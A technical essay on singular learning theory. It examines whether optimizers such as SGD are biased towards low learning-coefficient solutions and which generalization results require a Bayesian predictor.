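Accepting this reply means losing some of the properties that made λ attractive. The proof that smooth changes of coordinates don't affect λ holds only in the limit, so λ̂ at a fixed tolerance can depend on the coordinates used for the weights. Furman and Lau found that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network didn't change their estimates, but only with suitable preconditioning, which adjusts the sampler's steps to the scale of each weight. The other known properties of λ also don't carry over to λ̂, such as being a rational number determined by the singularity.

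Vaintrob's objection is therefore strongest against people who calculate a singularity's exact λ and expect a real network to show it, and weaker against those who report λ̂ as a measurement at a stated n, β and γ. Repeating the measurement at several temperatures would help to distinguish the two situations. If λ̂ stays constant over a wide range of nβ, the landscape has a clear exponent at those scales, although a different exponent may still appear at smaller loss tolerances, as it does for 10⁻⁶w² + w⁴.

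## Whether an optimizer responds to volume scaling

Sceptics ask what mechanism would bias SGD towards low λ. Any such mechanism must combine the volume law with a rule for how the parameters move during training. Gradient descent without noise is mostly insensitive to λ, but adding the right kind of noise biases it towards low λ.

### How fast gradient flow converges

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, so the weights follow dw/dt = −∇K(w). Take a loss with d separate terms:

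K(w) = ¼(w₁⁴ + … + w_d⁴)

Each term contributes 1/4 to the learning coefficient, so λ = d/4. Under the flow, each weight follows dw_i/dt = −w_i³. After a long time t, every w_i² is about 1/(2t), whatever nonzero value it started from, and the total loss is about d/(16t²). The loss therefore falls as t⁻² for every d, although λ grows in proportion to d.

The speed depends on another invariant, the Łojasiewicz exponent θ. This is the smallest θ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

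‖∇K(w)‖ ≥ C K(w)^θ

near the minimum. Gradient flow reduces K at the rate ‖∇K‖², which is at least C²K^(2θ). If θ = 1/2, the loss falls exponentially. If θ is larger, the bound gives a decay of t^(−1/(2θ−1)), which is t⁻² for the quartic loss, where θ = 3/4. *Convergence rates for an inertial algorithm of gradient type* (2018) finds the same threshold for a discrete method with momentum: convergence is geometric for exponents up to 1/2 and slower above that. Conventions differ, and *Exponential convergence of Sobolev gradient descent for a class of nonlinear eigenproblems* (2019) assigns w^k the exponent 1/k instead of 1 − 1/k.

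| Loss | λ | θ | Loss after a long time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | proportional to e^(−2t) |
| ½(w₁² + … + w_d²) | d/2 | 1/2 | proportional to e^(−2t) |
| ¼(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴) | 1/2 | 3/4 | proportional to t⁻² |
| x⁴ + y² | 3/4 | 3/4 | proportional to t⁻² |

The first and third losses have the same λ but very different speeds. The last loss is an example from *Gradient Flow in Morse and Analytic Settings* (2023), and its slow direction sets the speed no matter how many fast directions it has. λ adds up contributions from independent directions, while θ depends only on the slowest one. With a single weight, λ and θ determine each other, since w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k) and θ = 1 − λ.

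For analytic losses, the Łojasiewicz inequality also guarantees that gradient flow starting close enough to a minimum converges to a single point, as *Resolution of singularities and geometric proofs of the Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2017) explains. The inequality doesn't determine which minimum the flow reaches from further away.

### Which minimum it reaches

Squaring a loss K whose minimum is zero leaves its minima in place. The gradient of K² is 2K∇K, which points the same way as ∇K, so gradient flow follows the same curves at a different speed. The volume where K² < ε is the volume where K < √ε, so squaring halves the learning coefficient λ at every minimum without changing where the flow ends.

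When a landscape has several minima, the endpoint depends on their basins of attraction. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which the flow reaches it. Consider

K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴

One example loss has a minimum at w = −1 with λ = 1/2 and another at w = 1 with λ = 1/4. The peak between them is at w = −1/3, so 67% of the starting points between −1 and 1 flow to w = 1, the more degenerate minimum. Multiplying the loss by e^(6w) changes neither λ, because the factor is positive and smooth. But it moves the peak to about w = 0.46, so only 27% of the starting points flow to w = 1.

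Given enough examples, a posterior with a uniform prior on the same interval puts most of its mass near w = 1 in both landscapes. With the extra factor, the share near w = 1 reaches half at about a million examples and about 85% at a billion. The share for gradient flow stays at 27% because the population loss does not depend on sample size.

Gradient descent with learning rate η can also settle at a minimum only if η times the largest curvature there is below 2. On the earlier loss (xy − 1)², the largest curvature is 4 at the minimum (1, 1) and about 18 at the minimum (3, 1/3). With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent can therefore settle at the first minimum but not the second, although all minima of this loss have λ = 1/2.

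*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this condition to SGD in networks that can fit all their training data. It calls a minimum stable if SGD has a positive chance of converging to it, or to other minima arbitrarily close to it, from a set of starting points with positive volume. Stability depends on whether small disturbances grow or shrink over a random sequence of batches. For example, suppose the losses on two batches have the same minimum but second derivatives of 0 and 3. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent on the average loss multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.5 at each step. SGD multiplies it by 1 or 2, depending on the batch, so the distance typically grows by a factor of √2 per step. Gradient descent therefore converges and SGD does not, even though λ is the same for both.

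The order in which a network learns things can depend on the data and the initial weights too. Levine describes an exact solution for deep linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. With two weight matrices and a suitably aligned start, each component of the target has a strength s, and the network's estimate a of that strength follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. If a starts at 0.001, a component with s = 1 is half learned at about 3.5τ and one with s = 0.5 at about 6.2τ. In a reduced model with two weights for each component, both contribute 1/2 to λ at the final solution, so λ can't explain why one comes first.

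### Larsson's noisy walk along the minima

Gradient flow stops when it reaches a minimum. Larsson (August 2026) studies a learner that keeps moving because of noise. It follows the Langevin equation

dw = −β∇K(w) dt + √2 dB

where B is Brownian motion, which adds independent noise of equal strength to every weight, and β is large. This models SGLD, or SGD if its noise were isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions. The learning rate is then η = 1/β, and one unit of time is 1/η² training steps, so with η = 0.001 it is a million steps. Larsson starts the process on the zero set, where K = 0, and asks how it moves along that set as β grows.

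His example is x₁^(2k₁)x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, this is x₁⁴x₂², the earlier landscape x²y⁴ with the variables renamed. The zero set is the two lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. λ is 1/4 on the first line, including the origin, and 1/2 on the rest of the second.

Suppose the process starts on the λ = 1/2 line, at some x₁ other than zero. The loss rises steeply in the x₂ direction, so x₂ fluctuates quickly around zero while x₁ changes slowly. For a fixed x₁, the fluctuations settle into a normal distribution with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴), and βK averages 1/2. The force on x₁ is −β · 4x₁³x₂² = −4βK/x₁, which therefore averages −2/x₁. This gives

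dx₁ ≈ −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB₁

The process drifts towards the origin, and the drift gets stronger as the process gets closer. The drift doesn't depend on β, so it doesn't weaken as the learning rate goes to zero, although each unit of time then takes more steps.

The drift comes from the shape of the valley. The width of the fluctuations in x₂ is proportional to 1/x₁², so there is more low-loss volume near the origin. The drift −2/x₁ is the slope of the logarithm of that width. Random motion carries the process towards the wider part of the valley.

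In the limiting process, x₁ reaches zero after an average time of half its starting value squared. If the gradient noise for each weight has variance 2, as in Larsson's normalization, this takes about 500,000 steps from x₁ = 1 with η = 0.001. The process then stays on the λ = 1/4 line, where the two weights swap roles and x₂ drifts towards the origin with average force −1/(2x₂). This force is too weak to hold the process at the origin, so it keeps wandering along the line and passing through the origin.

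If k₁ = k₂ = 1, the loss is x₁²x₂² and λ is 1/2 everywhere on both lines. The drift is −1/x₁, which is just strong enough to trap the process at the crossing, where the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1. Half of all runs that start at x₁ = 1 reach the crossing by time 0.36. The probability of arriving later than t falls only as about 1/(4t), so the average arrival time is infinite. This is the pull towards a crossing of basins that the sceptics could not find, although the process here has isotropic noise.

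### The general theorem and its limits

Larsson's derivation for these examples is heuristic, but he proves a theorem for any nonnegative analytic loss with a nontrivial zero set. He divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points with the same λ and m. For each stratum, he considers an integral called the Dirichlet form,

∫ ∇f · ∇g e^(−βK) dw

which determines the Langevin process when f and g range over enough test functions. The theorem restricts f and g to functions that avoid any deeper strata and whose gradients run along the stratum. After multiplication by β^λ(log β)^(1−m), the integral then converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone, and that limit determines a random process on the stratum.

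This process moves continuously until it leaves the region under study or reaches a deeper stratum, meaning one with lower λ, or with the same λ and higher m. A candidate for the whole limiting process therefore moves through successively deeper strata and ends in the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero set. A separate valley with even lower λ has no effect, because the process would have to cross a barrier to reach it. The time to cross a barrier of height h grows roughly as e^(βh), so at β = 10,000 even a barrier of height 0.01 delays the process by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰.

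Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process converges to this candidate, and he leaves open how to join the pieces on different strata into a single process. The result concerns the empirical loss, not the population loss. It extends to connected sets of local minima and to weight decay, which adds a pull towards smaller weights along each stratum.

At realistic learning rates, the x₁⁴x₂² process can also escape the trap. If it stays within the square from −1 to 1, its long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−βK). At β = 1,000, it spends about 66% of its time more than 0.1 away from the λ = 1/4 line. At β = 1,000,000, it still spends 14% of its time that far away.

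### What changes with SGD's own noise

Isotropic noise is the theorem's most important assumption. If a network fits every training example with zero loss, the gradient is zero for every example and therefore for every batch. SGD then stays at the points where Larsson's process starts, unless something else adds noise.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same thing in a model of SGD on deep linear networks. The model assumes the weight matrices stay balanced and aligned during training, so each component of the target has its own equation. The noise in a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, then falls to zero. Without noise in the labels, the long-run distribution collapses to the single point that gradient flow would reach. The noise changes how long each component takes to learn, but SGD still learns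 stronger components first.

Label noise can create a pull without isotropic noise. Take the network f(x) = abx and train it on one example at a time, with squared error and labels y that contain noise. Write g = (abx − y)x. One SGD step replaces a by a − ηgb and b by b − ηga, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (a² − b²)

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each small noisy step brings it closer to zero. The earlier noiseless run ended at a = √3, b = 0, where a² − b² = 3. If the best slope is zero and g² averages about 1, SGD with η = 0.01 would reduce this difference below 0.001 in about 80,000 steps and end near where the two lines cross.

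SGD moves towards the more singular point, the crossing, because it reduces a² + b², the curvature across the valley, which is smallest there when the best slope is zero. The same calculation applies when the best slope is 1, where no minimum is more singular than another. The minima then form the smooth curve ab = 1, with λ equal to 1/2 and m equal to 1 everywhere, and SGD still moves towards a² = b².

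Larsson points to a more general 2022 result by Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora. They proved that if the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has nonzero curvature across it, SGD near zero loss converges to a diffusion along the surface and favours flat minima. λ is constant on each connected piece of such a surface, so it can't produce this preference. Larsson's methods cover more complicated zero sets but not more general noise. He identifies noise proportional to the Hessian as a particularly interesting open case.

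### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian*, which Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, tries to describe SGD late in training. At that stage, the distance the weights move often grows more slowly than the t^(1/2) of ordinary Brownian motion, where t is time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore compare SGD to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the pores are the regions of low loss.

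They model the probability density of the weights with a fractional Fokker–Planck equation. The ordinary equation describes how a density spreads and drifts under noise, and the fractional version replaces the time derivative with one that has a memory of earlier times. λ enters as the fractal dimension of the pores. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly the process explores new volume, which grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the distance travelled:

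distance ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

This step is doubtful because the dimension in the physical relation measures how volume grows with distance, whereas λ measures how volume shrinks as the loss decreases. For the loss x² with y free, λ is 1/2. Under isotropic noise, the process follows ordinary Brownian motion along y, so the explored length grows as t^(1/2) and d_s = 1 by definition. With these values, the formula would give a distance proportional to t, but the correct distance is proportional to t^(1/2).

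At a chosen length scale ξ, Hennick and De Baerdemacker assign SGD an effective diffusion coefficient

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

In a region where D is roughly constant, the long-run density of the weights is proportional to e^(−γL_n/D), where γ is a friction constant. With γ = 1, raising this density to the power nD gives the likelihood of the data, and multiplying by a prior gives the posterior. In this sense, SGD is said to sample a "tempered version" of the posterior. λ affects the result only through D, which acts as a temperature.

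Whether a higher λ raises or lowers D depends on ξ. If d_s = 1 and ξ = 2, raising λ from 2 to 3 lowers D from 1/4 to 1/16. At ξ = 0.5, the same change raises D from 4 to 16. The paper describes diffusion as faster where λ is low. This follows from the formula only if ξ is above 1, but the paper uses ξ = 0.5 in its comparison with the posterior.

The derivation also assumes that the noise can be treated as equally strong in all directions. The proof starts with noise proportional to the Hessian and shows that it gets arbitrarily close to isotropic noise if the learning rate is small enough or the batches are large enough. But the difference shrinks because all the noise goes to zero. If the noise is a thousand times stronger in one direction than in another, that ratio stays the same at every learning rate. In a quadratic valley with noise exactly proportional to curvature, SGD spreads equally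 far in steep and shallow directions, whereas a posterior spreads further in the shallow ones.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge some of the limits. In the conference abstract of *Almost Bayesian*, they restrict the main claim to "vanilla SGD" and to a local steady state "if it exists". They add in the paper that label noise could keep the weights circulating and prevent them from ever settling into the kind of equilibrium the paper assumes.

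### What the porous-medium experiments test

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tracked how far the weights moved in small language models, image classifiers and many networks trained on handwritten digits. A power law in t fitted the distances well, with R² values of about 0.98 for the language models. But they obtained d_s by fitting the exponent, d_s/(2λ), and multiplying it by 2λ. Replacing λ with any other constant would give an equally good fit and a different d_s, so the fit supports slow diffusion but not a role for λ. The predicted bound d_s ≤ λ also only restates slow diffusion, because it holds whenever the fitted exponent is at most 1/2. For the image classifier ResNet18, the exponent was 0.004, so the distance grew by only about 3% between the first step and the 2,000th.

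They compared SGD with a posterior using 500 training runs of a small ReLU network on 512 points that form two interlocking crescents. They grouped the SGD solutions into clusters, sampled an approximate posterior with SGLD, and measured the share of SGD solutions and of SGLD samples in each cluster. At first, SGD and SGLD favored different clusters. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

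This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated λ, so the posterior sample could easily miss regions that SGD had never reached. ξ was also tuned by how well the theory matched the observed SGD distribution. Most SGD solutions had fairly low estimates of λ, but we can't tell whether SGD is biased toward such solutions without knowing how common they are.

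### Changing the optimizer

One can also test the optimizer's influence directly by training the same network with different optimizers. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra et al., 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD), which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F. NGD takes larger steps in directions where the network's output is less sensitive to the weights. Since F can be singular, the paper replaces it with F + κI, where I is the identity matrix. A large κ makes NGD behave like SGD.

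The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). NGD ended with higher estimates λ̂ than SGD over a range of network sizes, and with a larger Hessian trace. Reducing κ raised λ̂ further. In another experiment, a network was trained with SGD until λ̂ stabilized, then training continued from the same weights with each optimizer. λ̂ often rose under NGD but stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. Increasing SGD's learning rate after the split lowered the loss sharply without raising λ̂, so larger steps alone don't seem to explain the difference.

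Saghir and colleagues suggest that the inverse Fisher matrix steers training away from degenerate minima, but the network f(x) = abx with zero as its target is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Its Fisher matrix F is nonzero only along (b, a), which is also the direction of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F + κI therefore changes the length of the step but not its direction. With small steps, NGD follows the same curve as gradient flow and reaches the same endpoint. If that endpoint is the crossing at a = b = 0, NGD reaches it sooner.

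Some of the measured difference may also come from the estimator, because the size of NGD's updates fluctuated after the switch and λ̂ is hard to interpret away from a minimum. Still, λ̂ changes gradually with κ, which is good evidence that the optimizer matters. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found a difference between SGD and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On handwritten digits, the final estimates averaged 12.5 for SGD and 3.1 for Adam, with large variation between runs.

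The definition of λ doesn't depend on the optimizer, but the optimizer affects which weights training reaches, so a low λ at the end of an SGD run is partly due to SGD.

### Which of these are posteriors under another name

Larsson's process is a continuous version of SGLD, so it already involves a posterior. Its weight e^(−βK) is an unnormalized tempered posterior with a uniform prior and with 1/η in place of the sample size times the inverse temperature. The process drifts towards low λ because regions with low λ have more volume under that distribution. According to his analysis, this drift occurs locally, before the process has explored all of parameter space, and only along connected paths. Both findings are useful for thinking about training, but the result still requires isotropic noise.

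*Almost Bayesian* derives its tempered posterior by assuming that the noise has the same strength in all directions within a region. Under that assumption, the form of the density follows from the ordinary Fokker–Planck equation for any loss, whether or not D depends on λ. The porous-medium theory is needed only for the temperature.

SGD with label noise on f(x) = abx does not sample from the posterior. When the best slope is 1, the posterior spreads along the curve ab = 1, while SGD with a small learning rate concentrates near (a, b) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1). One could predict this systematic preference from the noise and the curvature without knowing the learning coefficient λ.

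## Generalization error: what needs a Bayesian predictor

Foré's defence of λ against Skalse relied on a theorem about the predictor that averages the model over the posterior. Given training data D_n, this Bayes predictor assigns a new observation x the density

p(x | D_n) = ∫ p(x|w) p(w | D_n) dw

Its Bayes generalization error B_g is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to this density. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proves that

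E[B_g] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where E averages over training sets and o(1/n) shrinks faster than 1/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the predictor's expected excess loss is about 0.005 nats (units of natural logarithm).

The proof requires independent examples, a realizable truth, and the compactness and analyticity that the free energy formula also requires. Networks trained with SGD could meet all these conditions, but they don't predict by averaging over a posterior.

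### From free energy to λ/n

Since Z_n is the probability of the first n examples averaged over the prior, dividing Z_{n+1} by Z_n gives the density that the Bayes predictor assigned to example n+1 before seeing it:

F_{n+1} − F_n = −log p(x_{n+1} | D_n)

The expected value of the right-hand side is the entropy S of q plus the expected Bayes error after n examples. Watanabe's 1999 result gives the expected free energy:

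E[F_n] = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

When n increases by one, the first term grows by S and the second by λ log(1 + 1/n), which is about λ/n. The third term changes by only about (m−1)/(n log n), so the Bayes error is about λ/n.

This argument has a gap, because a bounded term can still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Summing the increments fills this gap, given Watanabe's proof that n·E[B_g] has a limit c. The total expected error over the first n predictions is E[F_n] − nS, which grows as λ log n. The limit implies that the same total grows as c log n, so c = λ.

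He also compared the prediction with simulations of models of increasing size. For the four sizes with a theoretical value, the predicted error rose from 0.027 to 0.034, and the measured errors were 3% to 5% higher.

### When the best parameters disagree

If no parameter reproduces q exactly, relatively finite variance can replace realizability, and λ/n is then the excess over the loss of the best parameter w\*. Let f(x, w) = log [p(x|w\*)/p(x|w)], the amount by which w does worse than w\* on one example. In this notation, the condition is that, for some constant c and every w,

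E[f²] ≤ c E[f]

Over n examples, the total loss of w exceeds that of w\* by nE[f] on average, with random fluctuations of at most about √(c·nE[f]). When nE[f] is well above c, it is larger than the fluctuations. Chance can therefore change the ranking of parameters whose excess loss is around 1/n, but it rarely moves much worse ones ahead.

The condition fails in the following simple model. Suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the model is a normal distribution with the same covariance whose mean must lie on the unit circle. Every point on the circle is equally far from the true mean, so E[f] = 0 for any two distinct points. But the two points give different distributions, so E[f²] is positive.

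The posterior concentrates on an arc in the direction of the sample mean, although that direction is due to chance. Averaging over the arc gives a better prediction than any single point on the circle, by about 0.63/√n. The error relative to the best parameter is therefore negative and shrinks as 1/√n, so it doesn't have the form λ/n.

For a neural network, the analogous case is two solutions that compute different functions but fit the true distribution equally well. Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie has a similar effect until n is large enough to distinguish them.

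### Drawing one parameter from the posterior

The Gibbs generalization error G_g is closer to ordinary practice because it measures the error of a single parameter. That parameter is a random draw from the posterior, and the definition averages the error over such draws. Its expected value is

E[G_g] = (λ + ν)/n + o(1/n)

The extra constant ν is the singular fluctuation. It is calculated from the variance of log p(x_i|w) over the posterior, summed over the training examples. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the expected sum as 2ν for large n. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) estimates ν from these variances by sampling the posterior.

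Averaging densities before taking the logarithm lowers the log loss by about half the variance of their logarithms. This reduction is ν/n per example, which is the difference between the Gibbs and Bayes errors.

Watanabe also derives the corresponding training errors, again measured relative to the truth:

| Predictor | Expected generalization error × n | Expected training error × n |
|---|---|---|
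| Posterior average (Bayes) | λ | λ − 2ν |
| Random posterior draw (Gibbs) | λ + ν | λ − ν |

In both rows, the generalization error exceeds the training error by 2ν/n. This gap between test and training loss is a common measure of overfitting, and it depends on ν, not λ, even for a Bayesian learner.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ and ν both equal d/2. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) proves that they are also equal in a class of singular models called quasi-regular. In general they differ, because the volume law depends only on the average loss at each parameter, while ν also depends on how the losses on individual examples vary.

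### Three learners in one model

Suppose the data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is N(w³, 1). The divergence from the truth is w⁶/2, so λ = 1/6 and the Bayes error is about 1/(6n).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter that gives the training data the highest probability. Here, its w³ equals the sample mean x̄, so its error is x̄²/2. Since x̄ has variance 1/n, the expected error is 1/(2n), three times the Bayes error.

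A direct calculation confirms the Bayes value. Write u = √n·w³ and z = √n·x̄. If the prior on w is uniform, the posterior density of u for large n is proportional to

|u|^(−2/3) e^(−(u−z)²/2)

Integration by parts shows that the posterior average of u(u − z) is 1/3 for every z. Let ū be the posterior mean of u. Across datasets, z has a standard normal distribution, so a second integration by parts shows that the average of zū equals the average posterior variance of u. Together, these results imply that the average of ū² is 1/3. To leading order, the Bayes predictor has the same error as a normal distribution centred at ū/√n. This error is ū²/(2n), and its average across datasets is 1/(6n).

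The same approach works for other odd powers, with numerical integration for ν:

| Model mean | λ | ν | Bayes error × n | Gibbs error × n | Maximum-likelihood error × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w³ | 1/6 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.445 | 0.5 |
| w⁵ | 1/10 | 0.206 | 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.5 |

All three models contain the same distributions, so maximum likelihood makes the same prediction in each. The Bayes and Gibbs errors fall because a uniform prior on w concentrates probability near a mean of zero, as in the earlier example of squaring a parameter, and the true mean is zero. If the true mean were 1, λ would be 1/2 in every row, and the Bayes and maximum-likelihood errors would agree to leading order.

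Watanabe's formulas contain maximum likelihood as a limit. For a posterior with inverse temperature β, which raises the likelihood to the power β, n·E[B_g] tends to

(λ − ν)/β + ν

where ν can depend on β. As β goes to infinity, the posterior contracts to the maximum-likelihood parameter and the term containing λ vanishes. In the w³ model, u then has a posterior variance of about 1/β. Since ν is β/2 times the average of this variance, it tends to 1/2. The formula therefore gives 1/(2n), the same as the direct calculation.

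Gradient-based training can give yet another expected error. Suppose gradient flow on the training loss starts at w = 1. If x̄ is positive, w converges to the maximum-likelihood fit. If x̄ is negative, w falls towards zero and stalls there, because the gradient 3w²(w³ − x̄) vanishes at w = 0. The error therefore tends to zero for half of all datasets, which makes the expected error 1/(4n). It is also 1/(4n) for w⁵ and every higher odd power, although λ decreases as the power increases. A little noise could carry w past zero and bring the expected error back to about 1/(2n).

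### Maximum likelihood in singular models

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) contrast the Bayesian generalization error, λ/n, with the maximum likelihood error, C/n, which they take from Watanabe's 2009 book. The constant C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process, a family of random values with a joint normal distribution. C equals λ in a regular model and is generally larger than λ in a singular one.

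The one-unit network a·tanh(bx) shows where this maximum comes from. Suppose the true function is zero, so the training targets are pure noise with variance 1. For each b, let ζ(b) be the chance correlation between the noise and tanh(bx), scaled to have variance 1. The best a for this b fits the chance correlation, which lowers the total training loss by about ζ(b)²/2 and creates a true error of about ζ(b)²/(2n). Maximum likelihood chooses the b with the largest ζ(b)², which also gives the largest true error.

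This selection effect can be large when λ is small. For example, a model might choose one of 100 uncorrelated functions and multiply it by a strength a. If the true function is zero, the loss depends only on a², so λ = 1/2. But maximum likelihood picks the function that best matches the noise, and C is nearly 4. The Bayes predictor instead spreads its weight over many of the functions.

C may not even be finite if the parameter space is unbounded. Watanabe gives the example of fitting a·sin(bx) when the true function is zero. If b can be arbitrarily large, the curve can follow the noise more and more closely by oscillating faster, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

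In singular models, the maximum-likelihood error depends on how many different ways the functions near the truth can fit noise, which the volume exponent does not measure. C/n is only a reference point for SGD, because SGD may stop early or settle away from the global minimum of the training loss.

Averaging seems to help in practice. In small networks, Murfet and colleagues fixed the early layers at a trained solution and sampled a posterior over only the last one or two layers, which gave lower error than the trained solution alone. But they warn that the theorem may not hold for approximations to the posterior that take less computation, because the free energy and the generalization error of an approximate posterior can have different coefficients.

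Restricting a posterior to a small ball around an SGD solution doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the resulting predictor averages over many networks instead of using only the trained one. The derivation from free energy also requires a prior fixed in advance, and the restricted prior doesn't meet this requirement if the same data determined the centre of the ball.

### Description length

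The sum of Bayes errors in the free energy derivation is also a code length. A sender who encodes each example using the current Bayes predictor needs about λ log n more nats than a sender who knows q, and this excess is called the redundancy of the code.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, obtain the same leading terms without a posterior average. They use a two-part code, which first describes one distribution and then encodes the data with it:

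- The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid, so that every distribution in the model lies within a divergence of a/n from some grid point, for a fixed constant a.
- They give each grid point a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter volume within a/n of it.
- The sender finds the maximum-likelihood distribution, transmits a nearby grid point, and encodes the data with that.

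The codeword takes λ log n − (m−1) log log n nats, up to a bounded term, by the volume law. Encoding the data with the grid point instead of q adds a bounded number of nats. A finer grid would lengthen the codeword for little benefit, since the maximum-likelihood distribution already has an error of about 1/n.

The proof assumes independent data, a realizable truth, finitely many possible outcomes and probabilities bounded away from zero. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, but think treating each full context window as one example makes it less of a problem for pretraining.

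This result covers a code built from a single fitted distribution, so it supports interpreting λ as complexity without Bayesian prediction. But it doesn't imply that the distribution's error is λ/n. In the w³ model, describing a grid point near x̄ takes only about (1/6) log n nats, while the maximum-likelihood error is still 1/(2n). The free energy argument can't convert this code length into a prediction error, because the code for n+1 examples starts over with a new grid point instead of extending the message for n examples.

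A short description does give a weaker guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a code fixed before seeing the data, a standard argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with a description of ℓ nats satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + √[(ℓ + log(1/δ)) / (2n)]

If ℓ is about λ log n, then with λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000 examples, the square root is about 0.026, while the Bayes error λ/n would be 0.0001. The guarantee applies to the grid point, not to the network before rounding.

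Urdshals and colleagues also tested practical compression on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the number of levels at that point increased linearly with λ̂ (R² of about 0.98).

This is evidence that λ̂ tracks sensitivity to rounding, but weaker evidence than the fit suggests, because both quantities rose during training and any two measures with a similar trend would correlate. The theory also gives no realistic value for the number of levels. It predicts (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight for a model with d weights and a tolerance of ε. Since the estimates λ̂ were only in the hundreds, the prediction for the largest model is less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The experiment measured compressibility but did not test whether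 more compressible models generalize better.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the average loss of a randomized predictor, which draws its parameters from a distribution ρ. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ to a prior fixed in advance. Unlike Watanabe's theorem, these bounds hold at finite sample sizes.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, apply the theory to a posterior proportional to the prior times e^(−ωnL_n(w)), where ω is a small enough constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss over this posterior is at most

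A/n · [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀]

where A and C₀ do not depend on n. Their main condition is similar to relatively finite variance: the random variation in a parameter's excess loss must be small when its average excess loss is small. The bound is larger than Watanabe's Gibbs error by a factor of about log n.

For networks of rectified linear units, Wang and Yang replace λ with half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, so the leading term doesn't grow when someone trains a larger network. The constants can still matter at realistic sample sizes. In their matrix-completion example, which recovers a d₁ × d₂ matrix as a product of two factors with inner dimension H, λ is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2. Their bound on the added constant is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, which can exceed λ log n unless log n is large compared with H.

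This theorem still covers a draw from a posterior, but the underlying inequality allows any ρ. Wang and Yang quote a 1999 version by McAllester that holds for every ρ simultaneously, including one chosen after training. One could therefore take the prior restricted to parameters near an SGD solution ŵ whose training loss is within ε of L_n(ŵ). If this set has prior probability V, the divergence is log(1/V), and the average true loss over the set is at most

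L_n(ŵ) + ε + √[(log(1/V) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8) / (2n − 1)]

for a loss between 0 and 1. This is a real route from low-loss volume to generalization, and it makes no assumption about how the optimizer found ŵ. But it uses the volume at one tolerance, including the constant factor that λ leaves out, and it measures volume with the training loss instead of the population loss. It also covers a random network near ŵ. Applying it to ŵ itself requires a further assumption, for example that ŵ does no worse on new data than its neighbours do on average.

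### A bound for one trained network

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a bound that does apply to a single trained network, whatever the algorithm. Suppose the trained parameter ŵ lies within a small distance δ of a global minimum w₀ of the population loss. Under their assumptions, which include realizability and an analytic loss, with high probability

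L(ŵ) ≤ L_n(ŵ) + 96 √[2λ(w₀)MB/n] + Cδ² + η

Here M, B and C are constants, and η is a small margin that determines the probability. The proof counts the loss functions near w₀ that are distinct at a given precision. If the Hessian at w₀ has rank r, moving in r directions can change the loss on individual examples in proportion to the distance moved, while moving in the other directions changes it only in proportion to δ². Counting points in an r-dimensional ball gives a bound in terms of r, and Muta and Imaizumi then use r ≤ 2λ.

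λ enters only in that last step. Keeping r would give a bound that is at least as tight, so the argument is about curvature, and the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes λ from the Hessian rank plays no part. The term Cδ² also stays the same size as n grows. And anyone who knows that ŵ is within δ of a global minimum already knows that its excess population loss is at most of order δ², because the gradient is zero at the minimum.

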